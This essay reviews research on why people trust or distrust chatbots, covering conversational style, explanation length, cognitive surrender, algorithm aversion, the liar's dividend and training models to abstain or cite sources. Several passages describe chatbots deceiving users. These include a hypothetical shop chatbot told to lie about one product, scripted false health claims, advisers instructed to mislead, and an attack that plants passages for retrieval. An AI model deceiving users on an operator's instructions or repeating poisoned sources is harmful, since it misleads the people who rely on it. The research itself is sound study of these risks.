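Few people test a chatbot before they depend on it. The homeowner asking about the Marlow 40 has probably never used the shop's chatbot, so any trust must come from experience with other chatbots, their reputation, general beliefs about machines, or the way the answer reads. None of these depends much on whether this answer is right.

### What users bring with them

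Experience is a good guide only if people draw the right lessons from it. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people decide what a model knows. Someone whose friend is fussy about grammar will expect that friend to write good sentences too, without having asked for one. The researchers argue that people generalise about language models in the same way. This works fairly well for friends, whose skills tend to go together, but a model can write flawless prose and then miscount the letters in a word. A homeowner whose chatbot has just helped with a letter of complaint may expect it to know a heat pump's temperature limit too.

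People who have no experience with an AI system can rely on its reputation, which reflects other people's experience. But a shop's chatbot may run on a well-known model while following instructions the shop wrote, and a customer can't judge those instructions by the model's reputation.

Beliefs about machines also affect trust, and they vary with the task. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 291 people in the United States saw headlines that either an AI or human fact-checkers had supposedly checked. Participants trusted the two about equally overall, but they preferred the AI for scanning large numbers of posts for suspicious signs and people for piecing evidence together.

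In a study of 1,502 American adults, participants found health advice from human nurses more credible than advice from AI, as Dolan (2026) reports in *People trust human nurses more than AI*. But whether the advice matched their intuition often made more difference than who gave it. Judging advice by intuition gives people some protection against absurd claims but very little against a false number that seems plausible.

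### A friendlier health assistant

The positive machine heuristic is a mental shortcut based on the belief that machines are accurate and objective. The negative machine heuristic is the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. Liao and Sundar tested in *Chat but Verify* whether a conversational style weakens the negative belief and so makes people trust false information.

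Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment in which Liao and Sundar told 477 American adults that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The assistant, Aida, followed a script that contained false health claims, each of which stayed on the screen for about eight seconds. Some participants got a conversational Aida, which greeted them, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. Others got a version without these features. Liao and Sundar told everyone that Aida used ChatGPT's technology, so a difference in reputation can't explain the results.

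Participants trusted the conversational version of Aida more. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Век reports that the style made Aida seem less cold and mechanical, but not more accurate or objective. Participants who found Aida less cold and mechanical also trusted the answers more.

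The effect of style on trust is more certain than this explanation of it, because Liao and Sundar assigned the style at random but could only measure what participants believed about machines. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, they instead attribute the extra trust to social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person. The two explanations are compatible, since an assistant that seems less like a machine may also seem more like another person.

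The experiment also varied whether people could check Aida's claims. One group had no way to check, one saw a cue but couldn't act on it, one had to click a button that checked the information, and one could choose whether to click it. The cue alone made almost no difference. Trust fell only among people who checked. When checking was optional, 61 of 122 people did so.

People who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, but that can't explain the result in the group that had to check. A bigger limitation is that Aida gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether people keep believing a true answer after checking it.

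### Longer explanations

Readers can also take the length and tone of an answer as signs of its quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probabilities.

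Participants generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. For GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic did no better. Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between how accurate people's confidence is and how accurate the model's confidence is.

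Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose them to cover the models' whole range of confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. A person could reasonably have expected a chatbot to do better than that.

They also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, but participants' estimates only 0.59 to 0.60. This finding is harder to explain away than the first, because general optimism about AI would not lower this score. The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it.

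In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", typically in nine words. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words long. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies, a difference that could easily be chance.

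Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than the model is. One is that post-training on human preferences may reward long, detailed answers because people like them. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

A model's wording can be corrected to match its confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the two matched, participants estimated more accurately how likely the model's answers were to be right, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, however. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one.

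All three models are old, and current ones get far more questions right, which should shrink the overestimate. But the remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to spot, since a wrong answer can come with an explanation as long and orderly as that of a right one.

### Following right and wrong advice

Confidence in an answer is an attitude, but *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured what people did with AI advice. Its three experiments gave 1,372 participants puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

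Participants with access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o could choose whether to consult it. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. In Study 1, the 238 people with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of the right answers and 79.8 percent of the wrong ones.

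Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender: adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. But the 79.8 percent probably overstates how much people deferred, because many would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. These figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the effect on those who did open it must have been larger.

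Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They averaged 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers.

The later studies added a 30-second time limit for some people, and a payment for each right answer and immediate feedback for others. The table shows how often people who opened the chat followed its advice.

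| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Payment and feedback improved both numbers, so they made people better at judging the advice, not just more suspicious of it. The experiment didn't test the two separately, so it's unclear which one mattered. People usually don't get feedback in everyday use. The homeowner won't learn whether the chatbot was right about the Marlow 40 until the first very cold night, long after paying for it.

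### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still do so when AI advice is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, and they chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered almost all the questions wrong. Participants never saw the model's name, so they weren't relying on a familiar brand.

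In one experiment, people without AI replied "I don't know" or left the answer blank 44 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when they could ask the AI. The drop was smaller in a version that also asked people to rate their confidence. In that version, people without AI declined to answer only 17 percent of the time, perhaps because the rating encouraged them to guess. Access to AI cut this to 1 percent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

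Across the experiments that measured accuracy, unpaid participants got 27.5 percent of the questions right without AI and 9.2 percent with it. The AI therefore replaced right answers that people would have given on their own, in addition to filling gaps in their knowledge.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, like the AI summary above a list of search results. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

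| Group | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong (remainder) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI, unpaid | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI advice, unpaid | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, paid | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI advice, paid | 7% | 14% | 79% |

With money at stake, people who saw the advice got twice as many questions right as unpaid people who saw it, but still did much worse than people who didn't see it. Under the payment rule, their answers work out to an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for people without AI and nothing for declining all six.

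Marcoccia and colleagues point out that this is unusual. In most research on advice, people move only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's. The University of Milan-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which people gave too much weight to their own judgement, even when the adviser was more expert. They seemed to accept that the adviser knew more on average but not in the case at hand. One possible reason for the difference is that few people have a view to defend on the colour of a cartoon turtle. The same is true of many factual questions people ask chatbots.

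### Stated trust and actual reliance

Surveys are a poor guide to how people come to trust an AI system. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about 42 percent of American adults who use chatbots said they search for information with them, as McQue (2026) notes in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The figure measures use rather than trust, since a user may check every answer or none.

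Asking people how much they trust AI comes closer to measuring trust, but a single answer has to cover everything from recipes to drug doses. Someone thinking of medical advice may truthfully report low trust and still accept the AI summary above their search results without checking it.

Stated trust helps predict who will rely on AI more. Shaw and Nave gave participants a short questionnaire about trust in AI. In Study 1, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. If one person followed half of the wrong advice, someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher would be expected to follow 78 percent. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may also have raised their trust. The scores can also only be used to rank people within one experiment, and can't be converted into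 a share of wrong answers accepted.

Hypothetical choices have a similar weakness. Shaw argues in an interview that showing people a supposed AI answer is different from letting them decide whether to consult a live assistant, what to ask it, and whether to follow its reply (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*).

### When deferring makes sense

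The chatbots in these experiments were far less reliable than a good chatbot is in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time by design, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model and questions that would produce errors almost every time. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got the film questions right, except for the hardest. Participants had no warning that the chatbots they used were so unreliable, and someone who follows a normally reliable adviser has not reasoned badly just because the adviser turns out to be wrong.

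The researchers largely accept that relying on AI can be reasonable. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) says deferring can be rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Frequent AI errors are useful in an experiment, but they make the average harm look much larger than it would be with a better system.

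Based on the Study 1 results, if the AI is right with probability p, people with access to it should solve roughly 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) percent of the puzzles. People working alone solve 45.8 percent.

| How often the AI is right | People with access, behaving as in Study 1 | Someone who accepts every answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 36% | 46% | 36% |
| 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 80% | 63% | 80% |
| 95% | 69% | 95% |

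Access to the chatbot helps on average as long as it is right more than about 36 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, people would gain 23 points over working alone, and would gain much more by consulting it every time and accepting whatever it said. (People might well behave differently with a better chatbot, so these are illustrations, not forecasts.)

Rejecting this AI's advice would usually be a mistake. Suppose someone consults it on 1,000 puzzles, it gets 950 right, and they follow its advice at the Study 1 rates. They would accept 881 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and reject 69 right answers and 10 wrong ones. So 87 percent of their rejections would be errors. Of the answers they accepted, 4.3 percent would be wrong, only slightly less than the 5 percent if they had accepted every answer.

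Steyvers and colleagues found something similar with much weaker models. Participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39 percent of the time.

A user who knows little has strong reason to defer to an AI that is right 95 percent of the time on the kind of question they are asking. The AI's average across all questions can differ from its accuracy on that kind. If one question in ten is obscure, an AI that gets 99 percent of common questions and 59 percent of obscure ones right still averages 95 percent. A heating engineer who can answer 80 percent of the obscure questions correctly should defer only on the common ones. A user who knows only the average can't tell when to defer, and the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that reading the AI's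 explanations would not help much.

The harm an error would do also matters. By the scoring rule for guessing, acting on an answer with a 95 percent chance of being right is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong film title on a quiz night is well within that limit. A wrong drug dose may exceed it, in which case a user should check the answer before acting on it, even though it is probably right.

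An average is also little help in judging a system whose operator chooses which answers are wrong. The shop could have its chatbot answer accurately about delivery times, noise levels, filters and every pump except the one it wants to clear from the warehouse. If the homeowner asks 20 questions and only the one about the Marlow 40 gets a false answer, the chatbot has been right 95 percent of the time. The 19 correct answers would give the homeowner good reason to believe the false one.

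## What makes people lose trust in AI?

On the first night at −18 °C, the pump will stop heating the house, and the homeowner will discover that the answer about the Marlow 40 was false. A failure like this can make people trust a machine less than its overall record justifies. But people react only to the errors they discover, and their distrust can spread to people and texts that had nothing to do with the error.

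### After a visible error

The best-known experiments on visible errors used statistical models, not chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people. In the first, participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Before this task, one group saw a model's forecasts for 15 students, with the true result after each one. A second group made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a cash bonus.

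The model was more accurate in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the tasks about business students, and nearly twice as large in a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even when they had also seen the human forecasts, although the model had beaten the human in 83 percent of those cases. People were more forgiving of human errors. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not reliably change people's confidence in themselves.

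Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, told them that the answer might be 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Participants moved 45 percent of the way towards this advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and to 149 if they thought it came from people. Participants also preferred the algorithm's advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction.

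The main difference is that Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had not seen the model's errors also tended to choose it. The preference for algorithms weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model's errors made people less likely to choose it even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

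Giving people some control may soften the reaction. Bohlen, Zschech and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which people were less averse to an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions. So people's attitudes to algorithms are not fixed. Irlenbusch (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *Human Trust in AI* from a survey of economic experiments since 2020.

### Chatbots that keep making mistakes

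Unlike those statistical models, a chatbot can argue for its answers. Jones and colleagues gave each participant five conversations with the same adviser, a model that argued for assigned answers. In the first four, the assigned answer was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

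| Participant's view of the fifth question | Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied less on an adviser that had always been wrong. But after four exposed errors in a row, 61 percent of the unsure participants still switched to its answer, compared with about 40 percent expected by chance. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

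A good record also made people more likely to give up a correct answer when the adviser was wrong. In the last two rows, the adviser's final answer was always false. People who were sure of a correct answer gave it up 67 percent of the time if they had seen four of the adviser's answers confirmed, compared with 38 percent of the time if they had heard the same four answers without confirmation.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. The model persuaded 90 percent of people after a perfect record and 55 percent after being wrong half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. This resembles the harsher treatment of machines that Dietvorst and colleagues found, but the human advisers were less persuasive from the start, so their rate had less room to fall.

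### Errors that nobody discovers

The groups without feedback are closer to ordinary use. An error that the user never discovers can't lower trust, since the user counts it as a right answer. Suppose one chatbot is wrong 20 percent of the time, but its errors are so plausible that a user discovers only a tenth of them. The user will think it is wrong 2 percent of the time. Another chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time, but the user discovers half of its errors and thinks it is wrong 5 percent of the time. A user who judges by experience will therefore prefer the first chatbot, even though it is wrong twice as often.

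People without feedback still noticed some errors. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the first four conversations covered questions on which participants had been very confident. When the adviser disagreed with them, participants accepted its answer 83 percent of the time if it was always right and 53 percent if it was always wrong. They also rated the always-wrong adviser as making more errors. But on a question they were unsure about, they followed the always-wrong adviser as readily as the always-right one.

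### Apologies and corrections

Who corrects a chatbot's error can affect how much people trust the chatbot. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people talk to Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Either Drew, a webpage or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry later corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally, but participants trusted Drew more when it corrected itself. They rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 in that case, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry made the correction and 4.76 when the webpage did.

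Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. However, they measured trust only at the end, and every participant saw a correction, so the experiment can't show how much the error itself reduced trust. Drew's correction was also scripted, but a chatbot can't volunteer a correction when it has no sign that it was wrong.

Much of the research on repeated failures comes from studies of robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an apology combined with an explanation as one of the most effective ways to repair trust. But according to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate, and breaking a promise to do better reduces trust more than simpler attempts at repair do. Sen and Lee cite research in which a robot that showed it had improved ended up more trusted than it was at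 the start.

An apology doesn't make a chatbot's next answer any more accurate. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab and Buccella (2025) asked 162 people to compare rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. The apology people like best could easily lead them to trust a chatbot that is wrong as often as before. Restoring trust without improving accuracy helps only if the error had lowered trust too far, as it did for Dietvorst and colleagues' model.

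### How distrust spreads

How much one error should lower trust in a system's other answers depends on what caused the error. If the shop's chatbot guessed the Marlow 40's temperature limit, the homeowner should doubt other obscure figures it gives, but not necessarily its explanation of how heat pumps work. If the shop told the chatbot to lie, the homeowner should doubt everything it says about products the shop wants to sell.

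Users are poor at working out why an AI adviser fails. Jones and colleagues asked participants who had seen the adviser fail four times whether it had made mistakes or been told to mislead them. It had been told to mislead them, but participants rated the two explanations about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

People can also lose others' trust by admitting that they use AI. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts and investors. Disclosing AI use reduced trust by 16 percent for a professor who used it for grading, 18 percent for a firm that used it in advertising and 20 percent for a graphic designer, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar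 loss of trust in an experiment with 547 people, whether AI had written the messages or only helped with them.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace this loss of trust to a belief that people who use AI depart from normal practice and are less committed to their work and less authentic. The loss has little to do with accuracy. Their paper *The transparency dilemma* reports that it was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

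The penalty for disclosure also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Trust fell further when a third party exposed it, so Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosure may be the better policy. Whether it is better depends on the chance of getting caught. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, people whose chance of exposure is below 50 percent lose less trust on average by hiding their use. Readers who distrust only those who disclose then penalise the more honest users of AI.

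### The liar's dividend

False text and fake recordings can also make people doubt real ones. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named one consequence the "liar's dividend", meaning that someone caught by genuine evidence can benefit by calling it fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a matter of probability, where a denial becomes more credible the more common people believe fakes are.

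Suppose a genuine recording shows a mayor taking a bribe, and voters can't tell real recordings from fake ones. Guilty and innocent mayors would both deny it, so voters learn nothing from a denial. If they believe that 2 percent of such recordings are fake, they should give the mayor a 2 percent chance of being innocent. If alarming news about deepfakes raises their estimate to 40 percent, they should raise the mayor's chance of being innocent to 40 percent, even if the true number of fakes hasn't changed.

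*The Liar’s Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about real scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians involved. The dismissals either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or rallied supporters against opponents. Both strategies raised support for the politician across party lines. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, notes that calling a story fake news preserved more support than apologising or staying silent.

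The false denials worked against written reports of a scandal but had little effect against video, and in one experiment a fact-check erased the politician's gain. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media, so a politician can benefit from them without making the audience more cynical about everything else. The result for video may be out of date, because convincing fake video is much easier to make now than when the paper appeared.

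In court, falsely denying that evidence is genuine can have procedural value for the defence even if the judges eventually reject the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who responds to a genuine video of an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned the voice.

### A cynic and a sceptic

People can reject a fake for poor reasons. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on an AI-generated recording presented as Sudan's General al-Burhan talking to a deputy. Commenters generally distrusted the post, but mostly because it clashed with their political views. Only 10.3 percent of comments mentioned the use of AI. People who judge recordings this way would presumably also reject a genuine one that clashed with their views.

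A cynic and a sceptic might each see 100 recordings of politicians, 80 genuine and 20 fake. The cynic assumes that almost everything is fake and believes one recording in five, regardless of the evidence. The sceptic checks where each recording first appeared and whether an independent source has confirmed it.

| | Cynic | Sceptic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fake recordings rejected, out of 20 | 16 | 16 |
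| Genuine recordings believed, out of 80 | 16 | 72 |
| Share of believed recordings that are genuine | 80% | 95% |

Both readers reject 16 fakes, but the recordings the cynic believes are no more likely to be genuine than recordings picked at random. Compared with someone who believes everything, the cynic rejects 16 fakes but also 64 genuine recordings. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if believing a fake does more than four times as much harm as believing a genuine recording does good.

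A liar can also deceive the cynic more easily than the sceptic. If ten of the genuine recordings show the mayor taking bribes, and the mayor calls them all fake, the cynic will still accept about two as real and the sceptic about nine.

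## What can developers build into a model?

Readers would have fewer false answers to catch if chatbots declined to answer questions they would get wrong. Ordinary training discourages this because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. Developers can change that scoring, let the model look things up, measure its uncertainty, or limit what it will write for someone who wants to mislead.

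### Teaching a model to decline

In an early method called R-Tuning, developers find the training questions that a model can't answer and train it to reply "I don't know" to them. The model can then start declining many questions it could answer. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied R-Tuning to the small open model Llama 3.1 8B and gave it a multiple-choice test. The original model got 82 percent of the questions right. After R-Tuning, it declined 88 percent and got 10 percent right, so at least 69 percent of all the questions were ones it had answered correctly before and now declined.

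Reinforcement learning gives finer control. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. If the model writes one wrong answer and one "I don't know", a plain right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under *TruthRL*'s reward, the abstention scores 0 against an average of −0.5, so training makes it more likely.

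Across four benchmarks, this training cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 53.1 to 20.5 percent, while its right answers fell only from 32.1 to 31.0 percent. But when Wei and colleagues trained the same model with the right-or-wrong reward, it got 36.7 percent right, so learning to decline meant nearly 6 fewer right answers per 100 questions.

The reward can also backfire. Early in training, the model's group of replies to many questions contains no right answer, and an abstention then always scores best. The model learns to abstain more, so it has fewer chances to produce a right answer and be rewarded for it. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". In the worst case, the model declines every question, and learning stops because all its replies score the same.

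The paper's own method, KARL, rewards an abstention only if none of the model's replies to that question is right. If even one is right, it penalizes an abstention as much as a wrong answer. The first stage of training also uses a right-or-wrong reward on part of the data, so that the model keeps trying to answer. The table gives the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of real Google queries. The last two columns add the net score when a wrong answer loses 1 point or 3.

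| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None, but told it may decline | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| TruthRL reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL comes out ahead when a wrong answer does between about 0.5 and 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Below that range the right-or-wrong reward scores better, and above it the more cautious TruthRL model does. So no single setting suits both a quiz app and a pharmacy. (The fall in right answers also overstates the loss of knowledge, since some of the 56.3 percent were lucky guesses.)

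These are small models from 2024. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining reduces wrong answers without severely reducing right ones, particularly in larger models. Two versions of Gemini 4 also often decline to answer on the Artificial Analysis benchmark, but we can't tell from their scores which training caused this.

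### Looking it up

A model that abstains leaves the user without an answer, and retrieval is meant to supply one. The system turns the question into a search query, fetches pages and puts passages from them into the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer with links to the pages.

Giving a model better information does not always reduce its errors. When Wei and colleagues gave the original Llama 3.1 8B retrieved documents, its right answers rose from 32.1 to 37.7 percent, but its wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1 to 54.1 percent, because it declined fewer questions. Combining retrieval with the TruthRL reward worked much better, with 44.4 percent of answers right and 18.8 percent wrong.

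A model that copies its source perfectly will also copy the source's mistakes, as the heat pump chatbot did with the dealer's page. Studies disagree about how good the sources are, even for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews by running trending searches for 40 days. The sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and found that the pages cited in overviews did worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six quality criteria.

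The studies probably disagree because they used different measures. Xu and colleagues used ratings of whole news sites, while Agnoli and colleagues checked whether each page named a qualified author, listed its references, gave dates and disclosed its funding. A reputable site can publish a page that fails all four checks. The topic doesn't explain the disagreement, because Xu and colleagues found the same advantage for cited sites within their health searches.

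Some sources are machine-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used detection software to check pages cited by four AI search engines. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), the software labelled about 16 percent of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes and AI-generated pages can be accurate, but a model can end up using another model's guess as evidence. People can also plant pages on purpose. Wei, Hu and colleagues describe attacks in which someone writes a passage to match a particular question, so that the search finds it and the model repeats it.

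A model can also misread a good source. One Google overview that Xu and colleagues checked described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but the cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Cited pages contradicted 2.7 percent of the 98,020 claims in the study and conflicted with each other on another 1.4 percent.

More often, the citation doesn't support the claim. An overview listed AXS as a place to buy Coachella tickets, but none of its cited pages mentioned AXS. The claim may be true, but a reader who follows the links can't confirm it. This problem affected 7.0 percent of claims, bringing the total without proper support to 11.0 percent. Two other audits found much higher totals.

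| Audit of AI Overviews | Questions | Text compared with each claim | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all pages cited in the overview | 11% |
| Webb | Hard factual questions | Passages that Google linked to | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Pages cited for that statement | 43% |

The middle row comes from Webb (2026), *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A claim that one passage doesn't support may be supported elsewhere on the page, so the choice of text to check against probably explains part of the gap. The questions also differ, as many trending searches concern sport and entertainment, while the health questions were often long and complicated. Agnoli and colleagues found that a further 20.8 percent of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent whose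 child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

In Webb's test, 91 percent of overviews contained the right answer, but only 39 percent were both right and fully supported. The widely quoted rise in poorly supported answers comes from 158 questions. On those questions, the share of overviews that were right but included at least one unsupported claim rose from 37 percent with Gemini 2 to 56 percent with Gemini 3, while accuracy rose from 89 to 94 percent. The Decoder gives the 37 and 56 percent as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's account they are shares of all 158.

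Agnoli and colleagues tested whether overviews with better-supported claims were also more accurate, using GPT-4.1 to grade them against criteria that doctors had written. They found no relation between how well the citations supported an overview and how accurate it was. Developers who fix the citations will therefore make answers easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate.

Developers can fix some citation faults with a simple tool. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses cited by ten AI products had probably never existed, since the pages didn't load and the Internet Archive had no copy. They then gave three models from 2025 a tool for testing links before replying. Dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1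 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged. A working link may also lead to an unrelated page.

Errors have more chances to enter longer reports. "Deep research" products divide the work among several AI agents that search, take notes and pass them on. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia. Of the passages that an agent copied from a single document, 3.8 percent had problems. When an agent summarised all the documents from a search together, 62 percent of the sentences had a problem, such as a missing citation or an unsupported claim. The agent that assembled the final report introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in it, and about 31 percent of those were claims that its notes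 didn't support. Telling that agent to avoid uncited material and giving it original passages instead of notes raised the share of properly supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

### Measuring how unsure a model is

If developers could tell which answers were doubtful, they could have the system decline to answer or search again only in those cases. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. In one example, a model was asked repeatedly what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

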